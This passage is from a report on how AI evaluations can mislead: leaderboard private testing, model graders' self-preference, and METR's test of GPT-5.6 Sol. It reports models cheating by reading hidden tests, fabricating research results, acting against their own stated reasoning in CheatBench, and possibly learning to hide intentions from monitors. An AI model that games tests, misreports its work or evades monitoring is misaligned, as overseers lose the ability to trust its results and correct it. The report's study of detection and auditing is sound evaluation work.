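The margins of error on these ratings were mostly around ±20 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, identical copies would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time, so chance could easily explain the first result. Chance would produce the 38-point gap only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one model in the second pair to the other. Two pairs are too few to measure how much companies gain from private testing, but they show that a company can move up several places by choosing between two candidates.

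### What developers learn from the questions

A company that runs its own model on the site also sees what visitors ask it, and testing more variants brings in more questions. Singh and colleagues report that their own share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. These questions are useful to the company because visitors repeat some of them. Of the prompts the researchers received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

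To estimate the value of Arena data, they trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only how much of the training data came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from the site. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size.

| Training data from Arena | Share of wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge |
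|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copies trained on Arena data became much better at Arena's questions, but their scores on the academic test fell slightly. Because a model did the judging, the experiment is better evidence that developers can train for this kind of test than of how many rating points they would gain. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard results correlate closely with the public's votes. That correlation might be weaker for models trained on the same kind of questions, because GPT-4o could come to prefer their answers more often than people do.

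### The Llama 4 Maverick that nobody could download

In April 2025 Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417. Meta's announcement credited the rating to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model it had released. The programmer Simon Willison missed this detail at first and wrote in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that Maverick was in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He later added a correction.

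LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. It added that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy did not match what LMArena expected of developers. LMArena also publicly released more than 2,000 of the battles and added the downloadable version to the site. On April 12 that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which cautions that score differences between models are often marginal. AiNews reports that Meta described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality".

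The rating of 1417 may have been accurate for the experimental model, but Meta released a different one. For someone who downloaded Maverick, the error was the difference between the two models' true ratings, which the selection effect cannot explain. More votes would have made the experimental model's rating more accurate, but only testing the released model could have removed the error. Voters could not have known about the difference, since they never learn which product an anonymous model will become.

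Meta disclosed the difference, but only in a short phrase that a careful reader missed. Singh and colleagues do not establish how the experimental Maverick's score compared with those of the 27 private variants, so the case proves that Meta substituted one model for another, but not that it chose the luckiest score.

### The operators' reply

LMArena first responded to the study by saying that its policy stopped companies from simply reporting their highest test score. "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly," it wrote, in a post quoted by Willison. He objected that LMArena had skipped the most interesting point, which was that companies could test dozens of models and release whichever scored best. Doing so would fully comply with the rule. In another statement, reported by The Decoder, LMArena said that it was "a positive thing" if early testing helped developers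 suit people's preferences.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answers the study in more detail, mainly on the size of the effect, the identical copies, access to private testing, the published rules, the training experiment and the share of open models.

Singh and colleagues claimed that testing 10 variants could raise the best score by about 100 points. LMArena replied that this figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of the variants' ratings arbitrarily. The criticism is fair, because the researchers did not know the real spread among any company's private models. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, which implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 65 for the first figure.

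LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The calculation above gives 14 for equally good variants, and Singh and colleagues get 18 from a formula that overestimates the effect for small numbers of variants. The two sides therefore nearly agree on how much of the gain comes from luck, but they disagree about how to describe the rest, which LMArena attributes to real improvements in the models. LMArena is right if the company releases the variant it tested and "improvement" means greater appeal to Arena's voters.

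LMArena pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so their scores were consistent with equal quality. This is correct, but it does not answer the complaint, because a company still gains by publishing the higher of the two scores.

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that any provider could submit as many variants as the system had capacity for, that large laboratories submit more because they develop more models, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had never tested models privately before the experiments for their study. They also found no private models from academic laboratories. This does not prove that LMArena turned any laboratory away, but one that did not know it could submit several variants would not have asked to.

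The operators also rejected the charge of an "unstated policy", because they had published rules on unreleased models in March 2024. But in the same reply they promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every provider may test multiple variants, so the published rules had not made this key permission explicit.

LMArena objected that the training experiment used ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions with an AI judge, and so could not show what would happen on a site where people ask new questions every day. Singh and colleagues had already acknowledged that they were estimating. Their headline gain of 112%, from 23.5% to 49.9%, should not be read as a gain on the public leaderboard.

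The last dispute was mostly about definitions. LMArena said the researchers had put open models at 8.8% when the correct figure was 40.9%. The researchers' paper gives 8.9% for models under fully open-source licences and 29.7% for models that anyone can download under more restrictive terms. Together these make 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

### The rules since then

By September 2025, LMArena's policy explicitly allowed all providers to test multiple variants before release (LMArena, 2025). LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles, while the official list had 47. It began to mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model had received "enough fresh votes" after its release. The operators had originally proposed doing this only when a company tested more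 than 10 models at once, and only until the model received 2,000 new votes. The policy covers more models but doesn't specify a number of votes.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy dated April 30, covers cases like the Maverick episode more directly. A developer may now have a model on the leaderboard shortly before its general release, but it must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The developer must also publicly commit to releasing the model within two weeks and keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days.

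The same policy sets different rules for public and private models. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not stop, and it publishes the score whatever it is, much as a journal promises to print a registered report. A developer can withdraw an unreleased model at any time, and Arena gives the results of a completed test only to the developer. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, keeps these rules and still allows multiple variants.

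Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to go further by permanently publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting each provider to a small number of variants, such as three at a time. Arena's policy includes neither proposal. One reason for caution is that a company that expected Arena to publish its failed experiments might run them privately with paid testers instead, and the public would learn even less. The researchers accept that private testing has legitimate uses, and a limit on variants would still allow them.

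Arena also has a growing financial interest in good relations with the developers. LMArena (2026), announcing $150 million in new investment, said that it earns its revenue by selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses, and that it works with OpenAI, Google and xAI. It began selling evaluations in September 2025, and by December customers were spending at a rate of more than $30 million a year. This doesn't show that Arena has altered a rating to please a customer, but it would now have to impose any stricter disclosure rule on companies that pay it.

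Public voting kept Meta from simply awarding Maverick a high rating. But developers can still choose which scores become public, and that choice can bias the leaderboard even if every voter is honest. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 tests of unreleased models, but gives readers no way to match them to the companies' published ratings. Even without the private scores, it would help readers to know how many variants were tested for each published rating. A reader who knew that a model was the best of 27 variants, each with 3,000 votes, could allow for about 13 points of luck until new votes came in.

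## AI companies' own models as graders: Anthropic's measure of automated research

Most evaluations lack the volunteer judges that Chatbot Arena has, and people would need weeks to grade thousands of long answers or transcripts, so evaluators often use a language model as the grader. When an AI company evaluates its own model, the grader may be that same model or a closely related one. In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its research its Claude models lead, using ratings made by Claude models.

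### How a language model grades

Suppose Aldane uses a model to grade the 1,000 transcripts from its log test. Its engineers write instructions that explain the job, and a rubric that defines each possible grade. One grade might be for runs in which the log stayed on and readable, another for runs in which the model sent the log to a file that nobody reads, and a third for runs in which the model switched it off. The grader receives the instructions, the rubric and one transcript at a time. It returns a grade, usually with a short reason, in a fixed format so that an ordinary program can count the results.

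The same runs had 60 failures under Aldane's strict rules and 20 under the lenient ones, so an engineer who rewrites the rubric after seeing early grades can improve the score without changing the model. *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to record each change to the rubric, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, brings together nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* also advises evaluators to adjust the rubric on different test items from those used for the final score, and to keep the logs of both the grader and the model under test.

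A model can give the same transcript different grades on different occasions, so the network advises evaluators to consider whether a simple rule would work instead. An ordinary program can check whether Aldane's log went off. A language model is useful for judging whether anyone was likely to read the file the log went to, which an ordinary program can't easily do.

People then grade a representative sample of the same transcripts, and the evaluators compare the two sets of grades. The percentage of matching grades can be misleading. If 60 of the 1,000 runs are failures, a useless grader that passes everything will agree with people 94% of the time. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

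κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the useless grader, both kinds of agreement are 94%, so κ is 0. A perfect grader has a κ of 1.

The network wrote its guidance for outside evaluators who use existing tests. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) that the guidance does not cover interpreting results or testing AI agents, although the network thinks many of the practices also apply to agents.

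### Anthropic's index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then studied how people carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

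The scale runs from AL0 to AL5 and comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the main levels and gives most of the results for August 2026. The shares for AL3 and below can be calculated by subtraction.

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | All of the work, with no human in the loop | None |
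| AL4 ("leads") | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a human supervises | 26% |
| AL3 ("collaborates") | Large portions of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing, or less than at AL3 | Less than 10% |

In February, less than 1% of the work was at AL4. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, gives 1% for March.

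The 26% depends heavily on where the judge draws the line between AL3 and AL4, because most of the work was graded AL3. If the judge had moved a tenth of the AL3 work up, the figure would have been over 32%. If it had moved a quarter of the AL4 work down, the figure would have been below 20%. The line is also hard to draw when, for example, a researcher gives Claude a single prompt and then sends back four corrections, which could count as either supervision or close direction. The large sample doesn't correct for a judge that is too generous, because the bias would affect all 15,000 tasks.

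The rise since February is harder to explain by bias in the judge, because a constant bias would have inflated the February figure too. To produce the whole increase, the judge would have had to misclassify about a quarter of all the work in August and almost none in February. This argument assumes that the same judge rated both months from equally good records. If staff began letting Claude write their progress updates in the spring, for example, the August records might describe its contribution more fully than the February ones.

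Records have gaps in any case. An engineer who quietly rewrites Claude's bad code may never mention it on Slack.

Anthropic has reasons to want either a high or a low figure. A high figure helps market Claude to customers and supports chief executive Dario Amodei's call for AI companies to coordinate on slowing down, while a low one would reassure people who worry that humans are losing control of AI development. Readers who want to correct for the company's interest therefore can't be sure whether to adjust the figure up or down.

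According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that the field lacks standard methods and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that the company believes other developers could produce the same index from their own data, with third-party validation. Anthropic also plans to have embedded evaluators monitor such figures. METR, an outside group, has since examined research speed at the company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

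The people who did the work could rate the same tasks as a check on the index, but staff ratings can also be poor evidence. METR (2026) thought an earlier Anthropic survey about the use of its models revealed little about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A better check would have people rate specific tasks from the full record, without seeing Claude's ratings.

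### Whether models favour their own answers

Researchers call a model's tendency to overrate its own answers self-preference bias. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, a conference paper cited in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), reported the bias in 2024. Later researchers have tried to separate it from two innocent explanations for a model's high ratings of its own answers.

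A judge model may score its own answers higher than other models' answers because its own really are better. An experiment that only compares the two sets of scores will count that difference in quality as bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore uses gold judgments, ratings that stand in for the real quality of an answer, and measures bias as the score a judge gives its own answers minus the gold score for the same answers.

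Suppose a judge gives its own answers 8.0 out of 10 on average and a rival's answers 7.0. The simple comparison gives a bias of 1 point. If the gold scores are 7.7 and 7.0, only 0.3 points are bias and the other 0.7 are a difference in quality. Gold scores for both models are useful because they show whether the judge overrates the rival too. If it also gave the rival's answers 0.3 points too much, it would be equally lenient with both, and the ranking would not be affected.

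The other explanation is that the judge may be out of its depth. A model that gets a hard question wrong will often fail to recognise the right answer, and may vote for a wrong one whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a baseline to allow for this. The researchers compare a judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for the wrong answers of another model of similar ability:

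Self-preference = P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for a similar model's wrong answer)

If a judge votes for its own wrong answers on 40 of 100 hard questions and for the other model's wrong answers on 35, its self-preference is 5 percentage points. Of the 40 votes for its own wrong answers, 35 are mistakes it would probably have made anyway. Those mistakes still damage an evaluation, but a grader from another developer would not necessarily make fewer of them.

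This baseline can hide a judge's bias towards models from its own developer. If the comparison model also comes from that developer and the judge favours both equally, the two terms cancel out and the measured self-preference is zero. A company that grades its new model with an older one would want to detect this bias, so it should choose a comparison model from a different family.

Readers have no standard correction to apply to a score from a company's own grader. *Beyond the Surface* finds that the style of the text and the judge's post-training data (the material developers use to refine a model after its initial training) influence the bias. An estimate of the bias for one judge and one set of answers therefore may not hold for another.

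It is also uncertain how far these experiments apply to Anthropic's index. They test whether a judge overrates the quality of its own answers, while Anthropic's judge had to rate how much of a task Claude had done. A model could overrate Claude's prose and still describe Claude's role correctly. Settling this would require testing the judge on tasks where people had independently established Claude's share.

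### How a small bias reverses a ranking

Suppose Aldane's grader compares Aldane's model with a rival's, using 1,000 runs of each. The grader passes every good run, but it also passes 10% of true failures by models from its own family and 2% of true failures by other models.

| | Aldane's model | Rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | 260 | 250 |
| True failures that the grader passes | 26 | 5 |
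| Failures in the published result | 234 | 245 |

Aldane's model has 10 more failures than its rival but appears to have 11 fewer. If the true numbers of failures are *a* for Aldane's model and *b* for the rival, Aldane's model looks better whenever 0.90*a* < 0.98*b*, or when *a* is less than about 1.09*b*. It can therefore fail almost 9% more often than the rival and still look better, but it would look worse if it failed twice as often.

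The usual check against human graders could miss this. Even if people graded all 2,000 runs without error, Aldane's grader would agree with them on 1,969, or 98%, and κ would be 0.96. Aldane could truthfully publish both figures as evidence of an excellent grader. To see the problem, readers need to know, for each company's models, what share of the true failures the grader passed.

Human graders can also correct the result. The network's guidance mentions prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many machine grades with a smaller number of human ones. In the simplest version, evaluators start with the failure rate from the machine grades and add the average difference between human and machine grades in a random sample. Aldane's grader gives a failure rate of 23.4%. If people regraded a random sample of 200 of those runs, they would, on average, find a failure rate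 2.6 percentage points higher than the grader did on the same runs. Adding that difference gives the correct rate of 26%.

However, with only 200 runs, the correction has a margin of error of about two points either way, and the models are only one point apart. People would have to grade about 550 of each model's 1,000 runs to reduce the margin on the difference between the models to one point, and that margin would still leave out random variation in the runs themselves. A small human check is good for detecting a badly biased grader, but it can't show which of two closely matched models is better.

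The sample also has to include runs that the grader passed. Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents has a different purpose. Mint reports that an automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people. This is a sensible way to use a small number of reviewers, but those 50 cases can't show how often the system overlooks something. To measure that, people would also have to read a random sample of transcripts that nothing had flagged.

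Aldane could try to prevent the bias by hiding which company's model produced each transcript. Blind grading works less well if the grader can recognise related models by their style. Aldane could have another program rewrite the transcripts in neutral language, but this might remove evidence that the grader needs. Anthropic could not use blind grading for its index, because a judge can't rate Claude's share of a task without information on what Claude did.

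A grader from another developer is unrelated to Aldane's model, but it may favour models from its own family and may share some training data with Aldane's. Aldane would also have to let a competitor's model read its confidential transcripts. The network suggests that evaluators consider using several judges and calculate how often they agree. This is most useful if the judges come from different developers and the evaluators publish each judge's ranking separately. Self-preference is an unlikely explanation if every judge puts Aldane's model first, but if only Aldane's judge does, readers know to distrust the ranking. Judges with similar training can still make the same mistake, so their agreement does not replace the human sample.

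### Agents that review and write up their own work

AI agents can now run experiments, judge the results and write a paper about them, so one system may do most of the jobs in an evaluation. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) let agents do all of this but gave the final grading to people. They took the central questions of two unpublished research papers, one about language model personas and the other about AI models that work with tables of data. They gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days to work, $3,000 in model credit and further credit for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

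They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done almost all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments. But they had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them too early and made no substantial progress on the questions. When the researchers repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw similar failures.

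Each agent could send its draft to a second agent, which saw only the draft and a conference review form. In fifteen rounds of review, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. In the paper on personas, for example, both it and the human reviewer complained that the agent had picked the personality traits by hand. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also consulted outside AI reviewing tools. The most lenient of these recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. Self-review therefore produced fairly accurate criticism, but the agents were free to keep their approach and give weight to the most lenient review.

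Kirgis and colleagues do not claim that the reviewing agent could tell good research from bad. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times. Also giving the agent strong human-written papers would show whether it could recognise good work.

The study also provides some evidence on whether agents report their own failures. Kirgis and colleagues read the raw records of the model's work and all the code the agents had saved, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a better story. The agents tended to start with attractive claims and abandon them when the tests went badly. When a new test seemed to overturn one agent's negative conclusion, the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error.

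This is encouraging, but it comes from a few runs, and the researchers had told the agents they were being evaluated. An agent might report less fully when it doesn't expect anyone to read its records. It is also a null result from a search for misconduct, though it is stronger than a null result from the papers alone because the researchers could check them against the underlying work.

The papers were misleading even without hidden experiments, because the agents presented null results from weak tests as substantial findings. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could.

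The human graders also had biases to guard against. They had already answered the same questions by other methods, knew that an AI had written the papers, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that other experts could disagree with them. They considered blind conference review a weaker test, partly because a developer can submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances, much as a company on Chatbot Arena can release only its best variant.

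Blind human reviewers also disagree with each other. Kirgis and colleagues recount that when the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees in 2014 and again in 2021, the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. If evaluators publish how often an AI grader disagrees with a human, the figure is therefore hard to interpret unless they also publish how often two humans disagree. A grader that differs from an expert on a quarter of research papers might be as reliable as a second expert, but the same rate would be alarming if the grader were judging whether Aldane's model had switched off its log.

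## Finding failures that a score leaves out: METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Graders also have to decide how to treat correct answers that a model got by cheating. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The result was about 11 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

### What the hours measure

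The hours measure how difficult a task is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person would need, and the 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. An 11-hour horizon therefore refers to 11 hours of a person's work, which the model usually finishes several times faster.

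If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

A larger *b* means success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. When the curve is shallow, small changes in the data can change a long horizon a lot. For example, if *b* is 0.5 and the curve predicts 60% success on 16-hour tasks, the horizon is 36 hours. If the predicted success rate were 80% instead, the horizon would be 256 hours.

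*OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (The Decoder) reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. At six runs each, that is 30 runs, so a change in six results would move the score on these tasks from 60% to 80%. METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks.

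### Three ways to count a cheat

METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol accessed hidden tests and expected answers. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. R&D World reports that OpenAI also acknowledges cheating and fabricated research results in its system card.

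An invented example shows why the counting rule matters. A model makes 100 runs. It succeeds without cheating in 40, fails without cheating in 30 and passes by cheating in the other 30. The table shows the result under each rule, both for these runs and for METR's measurement.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate in the 100 invented runs | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
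| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 40 of 100, or 40% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 40 of 70, or 57% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 70 of 100, or 70% | Over 270 hours | None published |

METR does not consider any of the three horizons a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

Nobody knows what the model would have done in the 30 cheating runs if it had worked honestly. The first rule assumes that it would have failed every time, and the last assumes that it would always have succeeded. Discarding the runs amounts to assuming that it would have succeeded in 57% of them, the same rate as in its honest runs. This may look like a fair compromise, but it goes wrong if the model cheats mostly on hard tasks. Suppose that half of the 100 runs were on short tasks and half on long ones:

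| | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheats | Success rate without the cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 35 | 10 | 5 | 78% |
| Long tasks | 5 | 20 | 25 | 20% |
| All tasks | 40 | 30 | 30 | 57% |

The average of 78% and 20% is 49%. The overall figure is higher because discarding the cheating runs removes half of the runs on long tasks but only a tenth of those on short ones. METR had a more extreme version of this problem, because without the cheating runs it had no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of its interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

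### What one figure hides

A reader who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would not learn that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated. In the invented example, a model that failed honestly 60 times would also score 40%, but a customer would worry about the two models for quite different reasons. A reader who saw only the figure of over 270 hours would credit the model with work it hadn't done.

Printing the interval would not solve this, because METR calculates it under one counting rule, which leaves out the uncertainty about which rule to choose. The interval around 11.3 hours ends at 40 hours, so it excludes both of the other estimates.

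The cautious choice also depends on what the reader wants to know. Counting cheating as failure keeps a buyer from overestimating how much useful work a model can do. But it may lead someone checking for dangerous abilities to underestimate the model, because a model that could have solved a task honestly gets no credit when it takes a shortcut. Finding a bug in a test environment also takes skill, and evaluators who worry about hacking would want to know that a model has that skill.

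METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend and on other test scores OpenAI had shared. Because METR published all three horizons and rejected them, readers can tell that its conclusions depend on other evidence, some of it from OpenAI.

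The two lower figures also depend on reviewers catching the cheats. If reviewers missed 10 of the 30 cheats in the invented runs, they would count those 10 as honest successes. The first rule would then give 50% instead of 40%, and the second 63% instead of 57%.

### Reading the transcripts

A cheating run and an honest success can have the same score, so someone has to look at what the model did. METR flags suspicious runs by hand, with keyword searches and with language models. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also had access to the raw chain of thought, the text that a model writes while working out what to do. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning had detected many cases of cheating.

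People can notice a kind of misbehaviour that nobody thought to search for, but they can't read every transcript. If 5 of Aldane's 1,000 transcripts contain a serious failure, someone who reads 50 at random has a 23% chance of seeing at least one. To have a 95% chance, they would need to read about 450.

*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of very long programming tasks, used a language model to help audit all 1,300 runs for cheating. The model gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.3 marked the first step towards an exploit, such as probing the program that checks the answers, and 0.85 or more marked a deliberate bypass in the submitted work.

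An automated reviewer's instructions affect the kind of mistakes it makes. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) instructed an AI judge to answer "cheating" whenever it was unsure. This should catch more cheating, so it is a sensible rule for choosing which transcripts people should read. But it probably also flags some honest runs, which makes it a poor rule for calculating a cheating rate to publish. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for cheating detectors, instead instructs the reviewer to give a probability, so evaluators can decide how many false alarms they are willing to check.

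Another approach is to trace where each answer came from. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a tool that looks for the correct values in the output of the commands the model ran, the material it read and the text it typed. If the model typed a value that no computation produced, it may have copied or invented the answer. The tool also searches the model's messages for admissions and passes unclear cases to an AI judge. The approach works best for tasks with definite answers.

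Reviewers should also be careful about believing what models write about their intentions. *CheatBench* (2026) gave nine AI agents opportunities to cheat. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not read a colleague's designs and then immediately opened them. Models may also learn to leave such reasoning out. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5.6 Sol against its chain of thought, because such training pressures a model to conceal its intentions.

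Even perfect reviewers can't find failures in transcripts that they never receive.

### Running the test again

A second team can repeat a test without seeing the developer's transcripts. Suppose Aldane's model fails in 6% of runs, but the company discarded a bad batch and reported 30 failures in 1,000, or 3%. An outside team that does its own 1,000 runs should see about 60 failures, and chance would rarely produce such a large gap. If the team does only 100 runs, it should see about 6 failures instead of the 3 expected from Aldane's reported rate, and chance could easily explain that difference.

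This calculation treats every run as independent, but runs of the same task often have the same result. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Repeating a task therefore adds less information than the calculation assumes.

If a second team gets a different result, that also doesn't prove that the developer hid anything. METR believes that the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. *CheatBench* tested this by adding reminders such as "Don't cheat!" to the task. Reminders could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after one of them. For a fair comparison, the second team therefore needs the same instructions, tools and model version.

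The tested models may no longer be available. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, it calculated new horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because the public could no longer use some of the others. Outsiders can check METR's calculations because it publishes its raw data and analysis code, but they can't repeat the runs on tasks it keeps private.

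Repeating a test doesn't fix flaws in its design either. If Aldane's tasks are too short to reveal tampering, a second team using them will get the same reassuring null result.

### Matching the runs with the report

An auditor can count the runs in a developer's transcripts, server logs and computing bills, and compare the total with the number reported. If the records show 1,400 runs and the report covers 1,000, Aldane has to explain the other 400. Turner and colleagues found missing drug trials in a similar way, by comparing the FDA's files with the medical journals.

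Runs may be missing for innocent reasons. METR often has to restart its own runs because the software that manages them breaks or a task needs fixing. An auditor would therefore want a reason for each missing run, preferably one that an engineer recorded before seeing the score. The auditor could also compare reported and discarded runs of the same task, since crashes and tampering may both be more common on long tasks. If Aldane's model tampered with its log in 6% of the reported runs and 15% of the discarded ones, random crashes would be unlikely to explain the difference.

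Checking a written answer against its log can also show that the model never used the method it named. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an AI system that had to estimate the size of a population from documents that partly duplicated one another. Its answer named a suitable statistical method, but the log showed that it had only scaled up a small sample. It had downloaded data that would have helped it identify the duplicates, but it never used that data. The substitution affected the estimate, and someone who read only the answer could not have detected it.

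This kind of audit can't find runs that nobody recorded. A company that keeps the only log can also edit it, so bills from an outside cloud provider are better evidence than Aldane's own spreadsheet.

### Tests that disappear between reports

Readers can easily compare a report with the developer's earlier ones, without inside access or the company's cooperation. If Aldane's last system card gave results for short and long tasks and the new one covers only short tasks, readers can ask why the results for long tasks are missing. However, this method detects only the omission of tests that the company once published, so it can't reveal an unreported bad result on a new test, and it can't be used on a developer's first report.

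Evaluators also drop tests for good reasons. When METR enlarged its suite, it changed or removed some tasks because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. Keeping them would have made the new results easier to compare with the old ones but less accurate.

Gaps in a series of results can be just as hard to interpret. METR's time horizons page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record, because it can't test every model. Its policy is to publish a horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind.

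By August 2026, METR had not added GPT-5.6 Sol to the page. Someone who looked only there might have thought that METR had not tested the model, but METR explained in a separate post that it had tested it and could not settle on a number. A developer that drops a test could likewise name the test and explain why the results are missing.

### Planting known failures

An organiser can estimate how many failures a review misses by hiding known ones among the transcripts and counting how many the reviewers find. Suppose the organiser adds 20 transcripts with known cheats to Aldane's, without telling the reviewers which they are. The reviewers find 16 of the 20, along with 24 cheats in Aldane's own transcripts. If these are as easy to spot as the planted ones, the reviewers caught 80% of them too, so Aldane's transcripts contained about 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30 cheats and the reviewers missed about 6.

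This estimate is rough because the sample is small. Finding 16 of 20 is consistent with a true detection rate of 56% to 94%, which would put the number of real cheats between about 25 and 43.

A more serious difficulty is that organisers can plant only failures they can think of, while real ones may be subtler. METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol relies on a similar inference. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's fairly open misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But catching open misbehaviour is weak evidence that OpenAI can catch hidden misbehaviour. METR partly recognises this, since it says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI could test its monitoring more directly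 by planting failures that range from obvious to very subtle.

*CheatBench* plants opportunities to cheat instead of finished cheats. The nine agents' overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. These figures measure the agents' behavior, not how many of the cheats a reviewer would catch. *RH-Detect* comes closer to testing the reviewers, but its detectors are programs that judge transcripts, and their scores don't show how well a company's whole review process works.

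### Estimating what nobody found

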